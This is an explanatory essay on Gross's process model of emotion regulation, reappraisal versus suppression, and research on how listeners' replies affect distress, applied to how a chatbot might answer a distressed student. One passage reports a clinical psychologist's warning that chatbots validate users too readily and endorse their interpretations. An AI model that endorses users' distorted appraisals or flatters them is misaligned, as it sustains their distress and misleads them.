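# Cognitive reappraisal and how a language model should respond to disclosed distress

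## Gross's process model of emotion regulation

Emotion regulation is what people do to influence which emotions they have, when they have them, and how they feel and show them. Examples include biting one's lip in an argument, avoiding a neighbor who tells offensive jokes, and thinking of a job interview as a chance to learn about the company. The prevailing framework for studying it is the process model, which James Gross, a psychologist at Stanford University, set out in two papers in 1998.

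Gross sorted emotion regulation strategies by when they take effect as an emotion unfolds. *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation* (Gross, 1998) notes that other researchers had already collected more than 200 strategies people use to manage their moods, and such a list could keep growing indefinitely. Sorting strategies by the part of the emotion they change doesn't work well, because it groups very different acts together. For example, a person can keep a calm face by relaxing its muscles or by thinking differently about what is going on.

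Gross had in mind people managing their own feelings, but many people now take those feelings to a chatbot. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. About half of adults used chatbots at all, so that is roughly one user in five. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* gives the same survey's results by age: 20% of adults under 30, 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64, and 2% of those 65 and over.

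Other surveys give quite different figures, depending on the people surveyed and the question asked. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported on an Israeli survey of AI users, in which nearly a third of respondents, and almost half of those in severe distress, had sought emotional support or other help with their mental health. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reported a much lower share, 2.7%, among more than 24,000 secondary school students in England. Teenagers probably understand "mental health support" more narrowly than "emotional support or advice", which may explain some of the gap.

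A student might tell a chatbot, "My supervisor tore my draft apart in front of the whole group. I'm obviously not cut out for this." The process model gives a way to analyze an ordinary message like this one.

### How an emotion arises

In the model, an emotion begins with a situation that matters to the person. The person attends to some part of it and then appraises it, or interprets what it means for them. A response follows in behavior, felt experience and the body. Gross uses the term *response tendencies* because an emotion makes some actions more likely without forcing any of them, so a frightened person may whistle instead of running.

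*Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* describes a case close to the student's. A boss criticizes an employee, who attends to the boss's angry eyes and appraises the situation as "I am going to get fired". The employee's heart speeds up, and they flush, feel ashamed or anxious, look down, and apologize. The apology softens the boss, who replies that apart from this one mistake it is good to have the employee on the team. That reply creates a new situation, and the sequence starts again.

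The loop matters as much as the steps. *Controlling unwanted memories*, a 2025 review, illustrates this with crying and yelling, each of which creates a new emotional situation for the person who does it. A situation can also be internal. The thought "I am a loser" can start the whole sequence even when a person is alone.

In the student's message, the situation is the meeting. The student's attention seems to have stuck on the audience, "the whole group", and the appraisal is "not cut out for this". The student doesn't name an emotion. Shame is the most likely guess, though fear about the degree or anger at the supervisor would fit the same words. "Tore apart" is already an appraisal of the event, and someone else at the meeting might have seen a thorough critique. Typing the message is part of the student's response, and the listener enters the cycle because the chatbot's reply becomes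 part of the next situation.

### Five families of regulation

A person can act on any of these steps. Gross identifies five families of strategies, ordered by when they come into play. His later review, *Emotion regulation* (2002), illustrates them with a student facing a big exam.

*Situation selection* means approaching or avoiding people, places or things because of how they are likely to make one feel. The exam-taker has dinner with a friend who always makes them laugh and skips the last-minute study session with other nervous students. The student with the draft might decide alone to stay away from next week's group meeting. A listener might suggest seeing a friend tonight instead of sitting in the office with the problem. Staying away from the meeting could bring relief now but cause problems later, as in Gross's example of a shy person who avoids company to feel less anxious and ends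 up isolated. Choosing well takes some ability to predict one's own feelings, and Gross thinks people may need help from parents, partners or therapists.

In *situation modification*, the person stays in the situation but changes it. If the friend at dinner asks about the exam, the exam-taker can make it clear that they would rather talk about something else. The student could write to the supervisor and ask for comments in private from now on. A listener could help by asking, "Shall we work out how to ask for written comments before the next meeting?" Stress researchers have long called this problem-focused coping. Gross acknowledges that the line between situation modification and situation selection is blurry, because a big enough change creates a new situation.

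*Attentional deployment* means shifting attention within a situation, or away from it, without changing the situation itself. Gross's example is counting the ceiling tiles when a conversation turns upsetting. The student could put on a film. A listener could ask, "Which parts of the draft did nobody object to?" Gross also includes rumination here, which means dwelling on one's feelings and their consequences, and he cites evidence that it prolongs and worsens depressive symptoms. So a listener who asks a third time for details of the humiliating moment is also directing the student's attention, probably in a bad direction.

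*Cognitive change* alters what the situation means to the person, or the person's estimate of whether they can handle it. The exam-taker thinks "it's only a test" and stops treating the result as a measure of their worth. The student could remember that early drafts usually come back covered in comments. A listener could ask, "Were the comments about this draft, or about whether you can do research?" To change the student's estimate of their own ability, the listener could instead say, "You've rescued a worse draft than this." Gross also includes comparing oneself with someone worse off, and denial, so not every form of cognitive change is healthy.

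The last family, *response modulation*, acts directly on the emotional response once it is under way. Examples include exercise, relaxation, beta blockers, alcohol, and hiding one's embarrassment after failing the exam. The student might breathe slowly until their heart rate slows, or keep a straight face until the meeting ends. A listener might say, "Give your body ten minutes to calm down before you answer that email."

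In practice, one act often combines strategies from more than one family. Someone who goes to a bar with friends to forget a fight with a coworker has picked a new situation, moved their attention and perhaps had a few drinks. One chat reply can easily combine two or three strategies as well. Gross did not rank the five families from worst to best, and he listed the relative effectiveness of different strategies among the questions his model left open. He also did not treat regulation as good in itself, since the mental habits that let medical staff work calmly on a patient can also quiet a torturer's empathy.

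### Reappraisal and suppression

The model gave Gross grounds for a more specific prediction about two strategies, reappraisal (a form of cognitive change) and suppression (a form of response modulation). In *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation*, Gross (1998) defined reappraisal as "interpreting potentially emotion-relevant stimuli in unemotional terms" and suppression as "inhibiting emotion-expressive behavior while emotionally aroused".

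That definition of reappraisal is somewhat narrow. It suits his experiment, in which he asked people to watch an upsetting film with detachment, but it would be odd to tell the student to "try to see the meeting in purely technical terms". His other 1998 paper defines reappraisal more broadly, as transforming a situation in thought so as to alter its emotional impact, which does not require detachment. This broader sense is more useful for replying to someone. Reappraisal is changing an appraisal in order to change the emotion, either by interpreting the facts differently (reconstrual) or by judging the same facts against another goal (repurposing).

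Suppression means hiding only the outward signs of a feeling that is already there. If the student keeps a steady voice while the supervisor talks, that is suppression, but refusing to think about the meeting afterwards is attentional deployment.

Gross called reappraisal *antecedent-focused* because it works on the input to the emotion. If the appraisal changes, the response tendencies that would have followed arise more weakly or not at all. He therefore expected people who reappraise to feel less, show less and have calmer bodies. Suppression is *response-focused* because it works on the output, after the appraisal has triggered those tendencies. He expected it to reduce what other people can see but leave an unpleasant feeling about as strong. He also expected it to raise activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, because holding back a response that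 keeps coming is an extra task.

"Antecedent" means before the response tendencies have fully formed, and the student's had formed hours before they wrote to the chatbot. A reply therefore comes too late to prevent the first wave of shame. But because the process loops, the student appraises the meeting again each time it comes to mind, and a reply can influence the next appraisal before the next response. This seems a fair extension of the model, though the advantage of acting before an emotion starts may shrink when someone has already settled on an interpretation and feels strongly about it.

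### The extended model and its four stages

The 1998 model lays out the options for regulating emotion but explains much less about how a person comes to use one of them. In 2015 Gross published an extended process model to fill that gap. It is built from what Gross calls valuation systems, which evaluate something as good or bad for the person and prompt action accordingly. One such system evaluates the meeting and produces the student's shame. Another evaluates the shame itself and may prompt the student to do something about it. In this model, emotion regulation is the interaction between the two systems.

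The 2015 version had three stages, which are described in *REMOTION Blended Transdiagnostic Intervention for Symptom Reduction and Improvement of Emotion Regulation*, the protocol for a trial of a therapy built on them. The person decides whether to regulate the emotion (identification), chooses a strategy (selection), and turns it into a specific tactic that suits the situation (implementation). Related work by Gross and colleagues also discussed monitoring, and by the time of McRae and Gross (2020), in *Emotion Regulation*, it was a regular fourth stage, in which the person tracks whether the attempt is succeeding. *The Role of Cognitive Effort in Emotion Regulation*, a 2025 review, describes monitoring as comparing the current emotional state with the desired one, then deciding whether to keep the strategy, adjust it or stop.

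The stages help a listener distinguish mistakes that can look alike from outside. A chatbot that answers the student with tips on academic writing may have failed at identification, because it didn't notice the distress. One that notices the distress but offers a cheerful new perspective, when the student mainly wanted help with the supervisor, has failed at selection. One that chooses a sensible reframe but words it glibly has failed at implementation. One that repeats the same comfort after the student has brushed it off twice has failed at monitoring. The practical sections follow the stages in order, from reading a disclosure to checking whether the reply helped.

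### Regulating someone else's emotion

In 1998 Gross deliberately limited his definition of emotion regulation to influencing one's own emotions, though some of his earlier work had included attempts to influence other people's. He had come to regret using one term for both because the motives, goals and processes might be quite different. By 2020 the definition had widened again, and McRae and Gross wrote of influencing emotions "in ourselves or others".

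*Interpersonal emotion regulation* is the usual name for changing an emotion through another person, as when a friend comforts someone or suggests a new way to see what happened. Gross's reason for leaving it out in 1998 still partly holds. When the student regulates alone, the student goes through all four stages with direct access to the feeling. When a listener helps, the listener chooses the strategy and the words, but only the student can carry out the reappraisal and know whether the shame has eased.

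Three things a listener can do are easy to run together.

- *Validation* tells a person that their feeling is understandable, without judging whether their reading of events is right: "Criticism like that, with everyone watching, would sting for most people."
- A *reframe* offers or invites a different appraisal: "Could it be that this draft has problems and you are still cut out for the work?"
- *Endorsement* agrees with the person's reading of events, or with their blame of someone else: "You're right, your supervisor was out to humiliate you."

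In Gross's model, validation addresses the emotional response without changing the appraisal, while a reframe tries to change the appraisal. Endorsement reinforces the appraisal, so it would probably sustain the emotion that appraisal produces, however warm it feels to hear. The student's message also shows how easy it is to endorse an appraisal without noticing. Few listeners would agree that the student isn't cut out for research, but they would much more readily agree that the supervisor behaved appallingly, even though they weren't at the meeting.

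Everyday usage blurs this distinction. In *Is AI making your crisis worse?*, Goichman-Magril (2026) presents a clinical psychologist's warning that chatbots can validate users too readily and that repeated reassurance may reinforce unhealthy patterns. Part of that worry is about endorsement. A chatbot can tell the student that the hurt makes sense as often as needed without agreeing with the student's interpretation of the meeting. The worry about reassurance is harder to dismiss, because the student can come to depend on repeated replies even if each one is accurate and kind.

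## What laboratory tests of reappraisal and suppression show

Gross tested his prediction in 1998 by showing students a film of an amputation. Later researchers have used sad films, distressing photographs and conversations between strangers, but most have kept his basic method. They upset people on purpose, tell some of them how to handle it, and compare those people with the rest.

### The amputation film

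Gross showed 120 undergraduates three short silent films. The students just watched the first two, which showed an abstract pattern and burn victims being treated, to get used to the procedure. The third was a 64-second close-up of an arm amputation, which had produced disgust and little other emotion in earlier trials.

Before this last film he divided the students at random into three groups of 40. One group just watched, as before. He asked the reappraisal group to take a detached view, to concentrate on the technical side of the operation, and to think about it "in such a way that you don't feel anything at all". He asked the suppression group to behave so that an observer couldn't tell they were feeling anything. Afterwards the students rated their disgust from 0 to 8, along with 15 other emotions included to make the purpose less obvious. A camera behind darkened glass had filmed them,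 and four coders who didn't know the instructions scored the recordings. Sensors tracked heart rate, movement and three signs of activity in the sympathetic nervous system.

Both strategies reduced visible disgust. It rose by 2.30 points on the coders' scale among students who just watched, by 0.82 among reappraisers and by 0.35 among suppressors. Reappraisers also reported a smaller rise in felt disgust than watchers, with an effect of about d = 0.5 based on Gross's statistics. Suppressors reported feeling about as disgusted as watchers, and their bodies were under more strain. The pulse in a fingertip, which shrinks when blood vessels tighten, shrank almost twice as much in suppressors as in watchers.

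Gross had also expected reappraisal to calm the body, but on every physiological measure the reappraisers looked the same as the students who just watched. He suggested that the film may have been too strong, or that reappraisal may not affect the bodily part of an emotion. Either way, someone can feel better about an event while their body reacts as strongly as before.

The result on feelings calls for caution because the reappraisal instruction told people to feel nothing, so some of them may have reported what the experimenter seemed to want. In his 2002 review, Gross answers this worry with a replication by other researchers, who measured how strongly people startle at a burst of noise, which is much harder to fake than a rating. Seven students asked to stop the amputation film and none of them was reappraising, which also supports the result, though numbers that small could be chance.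 With 40 people in a group, Gross could easily have missed a small benefit of suppression. Disgust at a stranger's surgery also differs greatly from the student's shame after the meeting, because nothing in the film cast doubt on the viewers' own abilities.

### What hiding a feeling costs

Suppression leaves the feeling in place and can also impair memory. The same review describes memory experiments by Jane Richards and Gross. In one, people watched a film in which a husband confesses to an affair, and those who had to hide their reactions remembered fewer of its details. In another, suppressors were worse at recalling spoken or written information about a series of slides, while reappraisers did as well as anyone. Richards and Gross found no such loss for the pictures themselves, and Gross suspects that people use up their verbal attention by silently reminding themselves to keep still.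 If so, a student who spends the meeting keeping a straight face may take in less of what the supervisor says, and could then leave out the useful comments when describing the meeting to a chatbot. Nobody has shown this for group meetings, but the possibility is a good reason for a listener to ask what the comments were.

Suppression can also be bad for the other person in a conversation. Butler, Egloff and colleagues (2003), in *The Social Consequences of Expressive Suppression*, paired women who had never met and had them discuss an upsetting topic. In the first of two studies, one woman in each pair was secretly told to suppress her emotions, to reappraise, or to respond naturally. Only suppression disrupted the conversation, and it raised the partner's blood pressure. Reappraisers' partners reacted no differently from the partners of women who responded naturally. In the second study,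 suppression raised both women's blood pressure, made the suppressor feel worse, and reduced rapport between them.

That last result about feelings is somewhat stronger than Gross's, since his suppressors felt no worse than the control group. Hiding disgust at a film is probably easier than hiding distress from someone who is trying to talk about it. The social costs may also depend on culture. *Emotion regulation and culture* (2007) tested this possibility and reports the costs specifically for Americans with Western European values, whose suppression was associated with hostile behavior and with their partners forming poor impressions of them.

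An hour-long experiment can't show the effects of hiding feelings for years, so Gross and John (2003), in *Individual Differences in Two Emotion Regulation Processes*, used a ten-item questionnaire about people's habits of reappraisal and suppression. People rated statements such as "I control my emotions by not expressing them" from 1 to 7. Across 1,483 students, how much someone reappraised was unrelated to how much they suppressed.

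People who habitually used reappraisal had less negative mood and fewer depressive symptoms, while habitual suppressors had more of both. Gross and John report standardized coefficients, which give the difference in an outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in the habit. For everyday negative mood, the coefficient was −0.51 for reappraisal and 0.39 for suppression, though only 49 students took part in that study. For three measures of depressive symptoms, in a sample of 210, the coefficients ranged from −0.23 to −0.29 for reappraisal and from 0.23 to 0.27 for suppression. Habitual suppressors also had less emotional support from others (−0.48) and were less likely to tell anyone about their feelings, good or bad.

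Suppressors often said that they weren't being themselves with other people. This may explain why suppression was linked to negative mood in daily life, even though it made no difference to how people felt while watching the film. When Gross and John accounted for this sense of inauthenticity, the link between suppression and negative mood disappeared.

These findings are all correlational, and Gross and John acknowledge that they can't settle what causes what. People who are already depressed may find it hard to see events in a better light, and people with unsupportive friends have good reasons to keep their feelings to themselves. The experiments matter more for advising a listener.

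### Pooling the experiments

*Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons of strategies from the process model. A textbook page, *Which Emotion Strategies Work Best?*, breaks the results down by what the experimenters measured. A positive number means the emotion moved in the direction people intended.

| Family of strategies | All measures (d) | Reported feelings | Visible behavior | Bodily signs |
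|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentional deployment | 0.00 | no reliable effect | no reliable effect | no reliable effect |
| Cognitive change | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.55 | no reliable effect |
| Response modulation | 0.16 | no reliable effect | 0.90 | −0.19 |

This is essentially Gross's 1998 result on a much larger scale. Response modulation has a large effect on what others can see but none on what the person feels, and it slightly increases bodily arousal.

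Cognitive change has a real but modest effect (d = 0.36). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen person who uses cognitive change does better than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the strategy had no effect. This percentage is the share of a standard bell curve below 0.36/√2. For reported feelings alone, at d = 0.45, the figure is about 62%. A listener who offers a sensible reframe should therefore expect that it often won't help.

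Among the types of cognitive change, taking another perspective had the largest effect (d = 0.45), followed by reappraising the event (0.36) and reappraising one's own emotional response (0.23). The student might imagine how the meeting looked to a colleague, decide that the criticism was about the draft, or accept that anyone would feel ashamed for a day or two. Validation encourages something close to the last of these. If the comparison carries over, validation could bring some relief by itself, though less than a changed view of the meeting.

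The average effect of zero for attentional deployment is misleading because it combines two opposite effects. Distraction helped (0.27), while concentrating on the emotion or its causes made things worse by about the same amount (−0.26). This fits the suspicion that a listener who keeps asking for details of a humiliating moment does harm.

Webb and colleagues found that hiding the expression of an emotion (d = 0.32) was about as effective as reappraising the event, but most of that effect probably reflects calmer faces. This figure also combines different kinds of measures, people who try to hide an emotion generally succeed, and response modulation as a whole had no effect on reported feelings. Trying not to feel the emotion (d = −0.04) or not to think about the event (d = −0.12) didn't help either.

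In 2013, Hemenover and Augustine questioned whether these estimates were accurate and would generalize. Their earlier meta-analysis, *On the relative effectiveness of affect regulation strategies* (2009), had found larger effects, with d = 0.65 for reappraisal and 0.46 for distraction. Miles, Sheeran and Webb replied in *Meta-analytic estimates predict the effectiveness of emotion regulation strategies* (2013) that the critics had misunderstood which studies qualified for inclusion, and that their remaining objections were about choices of method. They also presented new evidence that their estimates predict how well the strategies work for important emotional outcomes over one year.

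The dispute matters fairly little for a listener. An effect of 0.65 would mean that the reappraiser does better about 68% of the time instead of 60%, and both teams agree that reappraisal and distraction help. It is less clear which of the two is better for someone who is already upset. When Hemenover and Augustine looked only at studies that had put people in a bad mood, or hadn't manipulated their mood at all, the effect of distraction rose to 0.95.

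### A test in 87 countries

A meta-analysis has the weaknesses of the studies it includes, many of which are small. *A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions* (2021) was a much larger single study. A research network called the Psychological Science Accelerator ran the test during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic and analyzed responses from 21,644 people in 87 countries and regions. It was a registered report, so the journal had accepted the plan before the researchers had any results.

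Participants looked at twelve news photographs about the pandemic, the first two for practice. One group learned reconstrual, for example by remembering that washing hands and keeping a distance protect people. Another learned repurposing, for example by thinking about how the crisis would leave hospitals better prepared. One control group reflected on their thoughts and feelings as they arose, and the other responded as they naturally would.

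Both kinds of reappraisal lowered negative emotion. The effect was d = 0.39 for feelings about the photographs, 0.31 for mood straight afterwards, and 0.24 for feelings about the pandemic as a whole. It shrank as the questions moved from the photographs to the participants' own lives, and 0.24 is probably the best guide to a problem like the student's. The benefit for feelings about the photographs was statistically significant in 33 of the 37 countries with more than 200 participants, and no country showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

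Neither reconstrual nor repurposing was consistently better at reducing negative emotion, though the researchers had expected reconstrual to be. This is possibly because people in each group used both. A listener therefore has little reason to favor one kind on principle. They could reasonably say "The comments were about the draft" (reconstrual) or "It's better to hear this now than from your examiners" (repurposing), and the choice can depend on which is true.

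The group that reflected on their thoughts and feelings is especially relevant because it came closest to expressing distress without reinterpreting it. They felt no less negative emotion than people with no strategy, and they felt very slightly worse about the photographs (d = 0.07). But they reflected alone, and a sympathetic reply might have changed the result.

Expectation may account for part of the benefit. The reappraisal groups believed in their strategy more than the control groups did, and the strategy worked better for people who believed in it more. This is a smaller problem for a listener than for a scientist, since a reply can still help someone if it works partly because they trust it.

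The researchers also didn't check how people felt a week later, and only asked them to predict it. This is typical of the field. Southward (2021) points out that researchers usually call a strategy effective if it reduces negative affect immediately after use, so nearly all of the evidence so far is about relief. These experiments can't show whether a strategy helps with recovery, such as whether the meeting will hurt less when the student remembers it next month.

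### When the emotion is already under way

The participants in Gross's experiment knew what to do before the amputation film began, and those in the 87-country test had practiced before they saw the main set of photographs. But a reply to the student comes hours into the emotion. The original theory implies that this delay should matter a great deal, and Gross subtitled his 2001 paper *Emotion Regulation in Adulthood* "Timing Is Everything".

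Sheppes and Meiran (2007) pointed out in *Better Late Than Never?* that people can start to reappraise at any point, even when they are already furious in an argument. Reappraisal had been classed as an early strategy, but it looked early because experimenters gave the instruction in advance. Sheppes and Meiran therefore varied when people started.

The experiments used sad films, including a documentary about Holocaust survivors whose families and society had abandoned them in a mental institution. For distraction, viewers read subtitles instructing them to think about something neutral, such as a flock of birds migrating in autumn. For reappraisal, the subtitles instructed them to watch as a scientist would, objectively and without emotion. In the main experiments, these instructions appeared either early or late in the film. A pilot study with 30 students checked that the films and subtitles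 worked as intended.

Distraction worked even when people started late, but reappraisal became less effective. Sheppes and Meiran's explanation is that people can dilute sad material with something else at any time, whereas someone who starts reappraising late has to keep looking at the material and overcome an involvement with it that has already formed. Sheppes and Meiran suggest there may be a "point of no return", after which a detached view is very hard to reach.

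In *Is Timing Everything?*, Sheppes and Gross (2011) proposed that the effect of timing depends on the strategy, replacing the general rule that an emotion is always easier to reduce before it intensifies. Brain recordings give this some support, since Schönfelder (2012) found that distraction and reappraisal have different time courses.

Reappraisal shows a similar pattern in everyday life. *The Temporal Deployment of Emotion Regulation Strategies During Negative Emotional Episodes* tracked the strategies people used over the course of an upsetting episode. Reappraisal was associated with lower negative emotion throughout, and more strongly at the beginning than at the end. But people tended to reappraise toward the end, and were more likely to ruminate or suppress at the beginning. A listener who arrives early could therefore be useful, although these are again correlations.

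The evidence therefore supports only part of the original claim, that *reappraisal* is easier early on. It doesn't show that late reappraisal is useless, and the student may be better placed than the viewers who started late, because the sad film was still running for them and the student's meeting is over. Sheppes and Meiran note that the end of an upsetting event can make reappraisal easier because it removes the cause of the emotion. They cite an experiment in which people who looked for positive aspects after a bad mood had set in recalled more positive memories than people who ruminated or were given no instruction. But a student who replays the meeting all evening is still partly exposed to the cause of the emotion.

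### Five predictions for a listener

Participants in these experiments followed instructions about their own emotions, and none of them told a listener about a problem and got a reply. Telling people to hide their feelings during a film is different from answering "chin up" when they describe a problem, and telling them to take a scientist's view is different from suggesting a new thought about a bad afternoon.

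An older study comes a little closer to a listener's reply because someone else supplied the new interpretation. In 1964, Richard Lazarus and Elizabeth Alfert showed students a film of a circumcision ritual, and some of them heard a soundtrack that denied the pain and emphasized the joyful side. Those students were in a better mood and sweated less than students who saw the film without sound. But by 1998, Gross knew of only one successful replication and at least one failure. The soundtrack was also untrue, which makes it a poor model for an honest reply.

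With that gap in mind, the research supports five predictions, some much better than others.

1. Changing what an event means lowers distress more than expressing the feeling does. The support comes from the effect of cognitive change on feelings (d = 0.45) and from the people in the 87-country test who reflected on their feelings and gained almost nothing. It is an inference that a new meaning still works when a listener suggests it. It is also an inference that reflecting alone resembles telling someone, who might offer comfort.

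2. Replies that make a person hide the feeling do not lower it. If a listener answers "Don't let them see you're upset" and the student complies, Gross's experiment suggests that the shame will stay about as strong. The untested step is that such a reply leads to hiding in the first place. In a text chat there is no face to keep straight, so hiding would probably mean changing the subject or deleting a sentence before sending it, and none of these experimenters studied that.

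3. Earlier is easier, at least for a reframe. This follows from the experiments with late instructions and from the study of everyday episodes. For a listener it would mean offering another reading before the student has spent a whole night rehearsing "not cut out for this". None of this research varied when a listener spoke, and a reframe in the very first sentence could easily seem dismissive.

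4. Very intense emotion needs something else first. The reasoning is that reappraisal requires people to stay with the upsetting material, while distraction still worked when they started late. That the "something else" could also be comfort or a break is inference. There is evidence against the prediction as well: Mitchell, Stasiak and colleagues, in *Emotion Regulation Strategy Use and Forecasting in Response to Dynamic, Multimodal Stimuli*, found distraction less effective than reappraisal at high intensity in a more lifelike setting.

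5. Controllable problems call for action. The experiments above say least about this one, because the viewers could do nothing about the amputation except ask for the film to stop. Gross did warn that unrealistic reappraisals could lead people to overlook hazards at work or an abusive partner, and Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013) argued that reappraisal can help or hurt depending on the context. Feeling better doesn't always make people passive, since reappraisal in the 87-country test left intentions to wash hands and stay at home unchanged. But the instructions there had told participants that fear can be useful. If the supervisor humiliates someone every week, a reframe that makes the meetings bearable could also make the student less likely to complain.

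## How a human listener's reply changes distress

A few experiments have compared reappraising for oneself with hearing a reappraisal from someone else. So far, reappraisal seems to work at least as well when another person supplies it.

In *With a Little Help From My Friends*, Sahi, Ninova and Silvers (2021) studied 40 pairs of friends to compare reinterpreting upsetting material alone with listening to a friend reinterpret it. In a later experiment, Sahi and other colleagues showed people upsetting images a second time. According to the NeuroLeadership Institute's *Latest From the Lab*, people reacted far less strongly to images a friend had reappraised for them than to images they had reappraised themselves, and the advantage lasted at least a day. *Close to the teacher, believe in the teaching*, a 2026 study of graduate students and their supervisors, cites a similar result for romantic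 couples.

*Put Your Oxygen Mask on First* (2026) found that helpers who felt worse themselves were less effective at lowering another person's distress. In each pair, the helper used any method they liked to lower their partner's distress at eight unpleasant images, while the partner listened in silence.

Reinterpreting a picture is fairly safe, though, because a friend can say that a woman in a photograph may be crying with relief without contradicting anyone. If the friend says the meeting wasn't so bad, they are disagreeing with the student about the student's own experience.

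### Why telling someone isn't enough

Most people believe that simply talking about a bad experience helps. *Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects* (Zech, Rimé and Nils, 2004) reports that 89% of 1,024 laypeople thought so, and almost nobody disagreed. People also act on this belief, telling someone about nearly every emotional episode, usually on the day it happens, though they talk somewhat less about shame and guilt.

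Bernard Rimé and his colleagues at the University of Louvain in Belgium spent years testing the belief that talking about an emotion discharges it, and their results repeatedly failed to support this idea. They usually asked people how intense an emotion was at the time and how intense it was when they remembered the event later, and took the difference as a measure of recovery. People who had talked more generally hadn't recovered more. Emotional events that people had kept secret also hurt no more or less than events they had shared.

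The group also ran experiments, because people may talk most about whatever troubles them most, which could hide a real benefit of talking. In one, 127 psychology students each interviewed someone about a recent upsetting event, steering the conversation toward the facts, the feelings or the meaning of the event, or leaving it open. A week later, the type of conversation had made no difference. In another, 278 students each interviewed two volunteers, who talked about an event that still troubled them, about a different emotional event, about something trivial, or not at all. Three days later, the emotional impact of the troubling event had dropped by a similar amount in every group, but the volunteers who had talked about something emotional rated the experience as more useful and more relieving.

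Talking about the meaning of an event helped no more than talking about the facts. A listener who asks what an event means, without offering or prompting a new interpretation, will probably hear the one the speaker already had.

*Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) sets out Rimé's explanation, which is roughly that a person has to bring back the memory to tell the story. They normally appraise the event just as they did the first time, so the same emotion returns. In Gross's terms, they go through the loop again with the appraisal unchanged. For example, a student who tells three friends "I'm obviously not cut out for this" has rehearsed that thought three times.

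According to Rimé, a memory keeps coming to mind while the event still blocks a goal or contradicts what the person believed about the world, or while the person still appraises it as they first did. The student may want to finish the degree, may have believed that the supervisor was on their side, and has concluded that they aren't cut out for research. Recovery requires cognitive work on thoughts like these, and ordinary conversation rarely includes it. People mostly talk soon after the event, when they are least open to a new perspective, and they mostly want comfort. Listeners tend to give it. The more intense the story, the fewer ideas they offer and the more they touch and console.

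Comfort still helps, because distress makes people want closeness and a sympathetic listener provides it. Nils and Rimé call the result *emotional relief* and distinguish it from *emotional recovery*, a lasting drop in the emotion the event arouses. They expect relief to fade within hours, and the distress and the need to talk to return. People easily mistake relief for recovery, which would explain why so many believe in venting.

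Debriefing brings people together soon after a traumatic event to describe what happened and what the worst part was. Zech and colleagues cite a review of six randomized trials of debriefing, of which two found benefits, two no difference and two some harm.

Other evidence favors talking. People who write about a trauma for 15 to 30 minutes on several days make fewer visits to the doctor afterwards, though Zech and colleagues point out that these studies don't test whether the memory becomes less distressing. In *Talking facilitates cognitive-emotional processes of adaptation to an acute stressor*, Lepore, Ragan and Jones (2000) showed 256 undergraduates stressful material and then had most of them talk about it. Over the next two days, those who had talked alone or to a validating listener had fewer intrusive thoughts than those who hadn't talked, and they felt less stress when they saw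 the material again. An invalidating listener reduced the benefit. In *Effects of Talking About a Stressful Event on Arousal*, Mendolia and Kleck (1993) found that people who talked about their feelings were more physiologically aroused than those who talked about the facts if they saw the material again soon afterwards, but less aroused and in a better mood if they saw it again two days later.

Talking can sometimes help people recover, at least from something they saw in a laboratory. Lepore and colleagues attribute this to people resolving what they had seen, which is closer to Rimé's cognitive work than to venting. People probably also have more to work out about something new than about an event they have already described five times.

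### A friend who comforts and a friend who reframes

Nils and Rimé tested the theory on 89 pairs of friends, couples and siblings. One member of each pair, a psychology student, was the listener. The other watched nine and a half minutes of film about child prostitution, cruelty at livestock markets and Nazi concentration camps, and then talked about it with the listener for five to ten minutes.

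Each listener was told to be either sympathetic or deliberately detached, and either to offer a more hopeful view of the film or to give no opinion, which made four combinations (a 2×2 design). Listeners supported the hopeful view by pointing out that pictures like these had helped to toughen laws on sex tourism, close the markets and bring Nazis to trial, and that human beings also develop vaccines and help the homeless.

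The viewers rated how upset they were from 1 to 10 right after the conversation, and again two days later when they rewatched the film, so the study tested recovery as well as relief. They also rated how much the conversation had helped from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages.

| Listener's reply | Upset right after talking | Upset two days later | Felt benefit of talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy and reframe | 6.50 | 6.09 | 4.62 |
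| Sympathy only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 4.47 |
| Reframe only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 4.23 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 3.70 |

Reframing lowered distress whether or not the listener was sympathetic. Across both kinds of listener, distress right after talking averaged 6.17 for viewers who heard a reframe and 7.10 for those who didn't. The gap widened after the second viewing, to 5.70 against 7.08. The reported averages and spreads imply effects of about d = 0.5 and 0.6, roughly what people achieve by reappraising for themselves. On both occasions, viewers who heard a reframe also reported less negative affect and thought better of human nature.

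Sympathy at first made people more upset (7.01 against 6.23), but this difference had disappeared two days later. Yet straight after the conversation, people with a sympathetic listener felt closer to that person and less lonely. Two days later, they rated the conversation as somewhat more beneficial (4.51 against 3.96), though the difference wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard. That rating was based partly on whether they thought the conversation had reduced their negative feelings, although their other answers suggest that sympathy hadn't reduced them.

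In Nils and Rimé's experiment, sympathy without a new perspective left people more upset than a detached listener did, though some of them may just have been more willing to admit being upset after talking to someone kind. Nils and Rimé also conclude that simply putting an emotion into words makes it worse for a while, but their experiment can't show that because everyone in it talked.

The reframing script also included validation. Listeners had to insist that the viewer's emotions were "completely normal and legitimate" before presenting the hopeful view. The detached listeners had the same script, so they also offered validation, even if they delivered it coolly. The experiment therefore can't show that a reframe works without any acknowledgment of the feeling.

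The facts may have mattered too. Learning that the cattle markets have closed gives a viewer a solid reason to see the film differently. A friend who wasn't at the student's meeting can't offer a comparable reason until they find out what the supervisor said.

Reframes may do less to reduce negative affect, which viewers rated from 1 to 5, when the listener is sympathetic. Two days later, a reframe from a detached listener had clearly lowered the ratings (2.05 with the reframe, 2.59 without), but one from a sympathetic listener had hardly changed them (2.42 against 2.52). With about 20 people in each group, this pattern could easily be due to chance, and the ratings of upset don't show it.

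### Challenging listeners and people's own troubles

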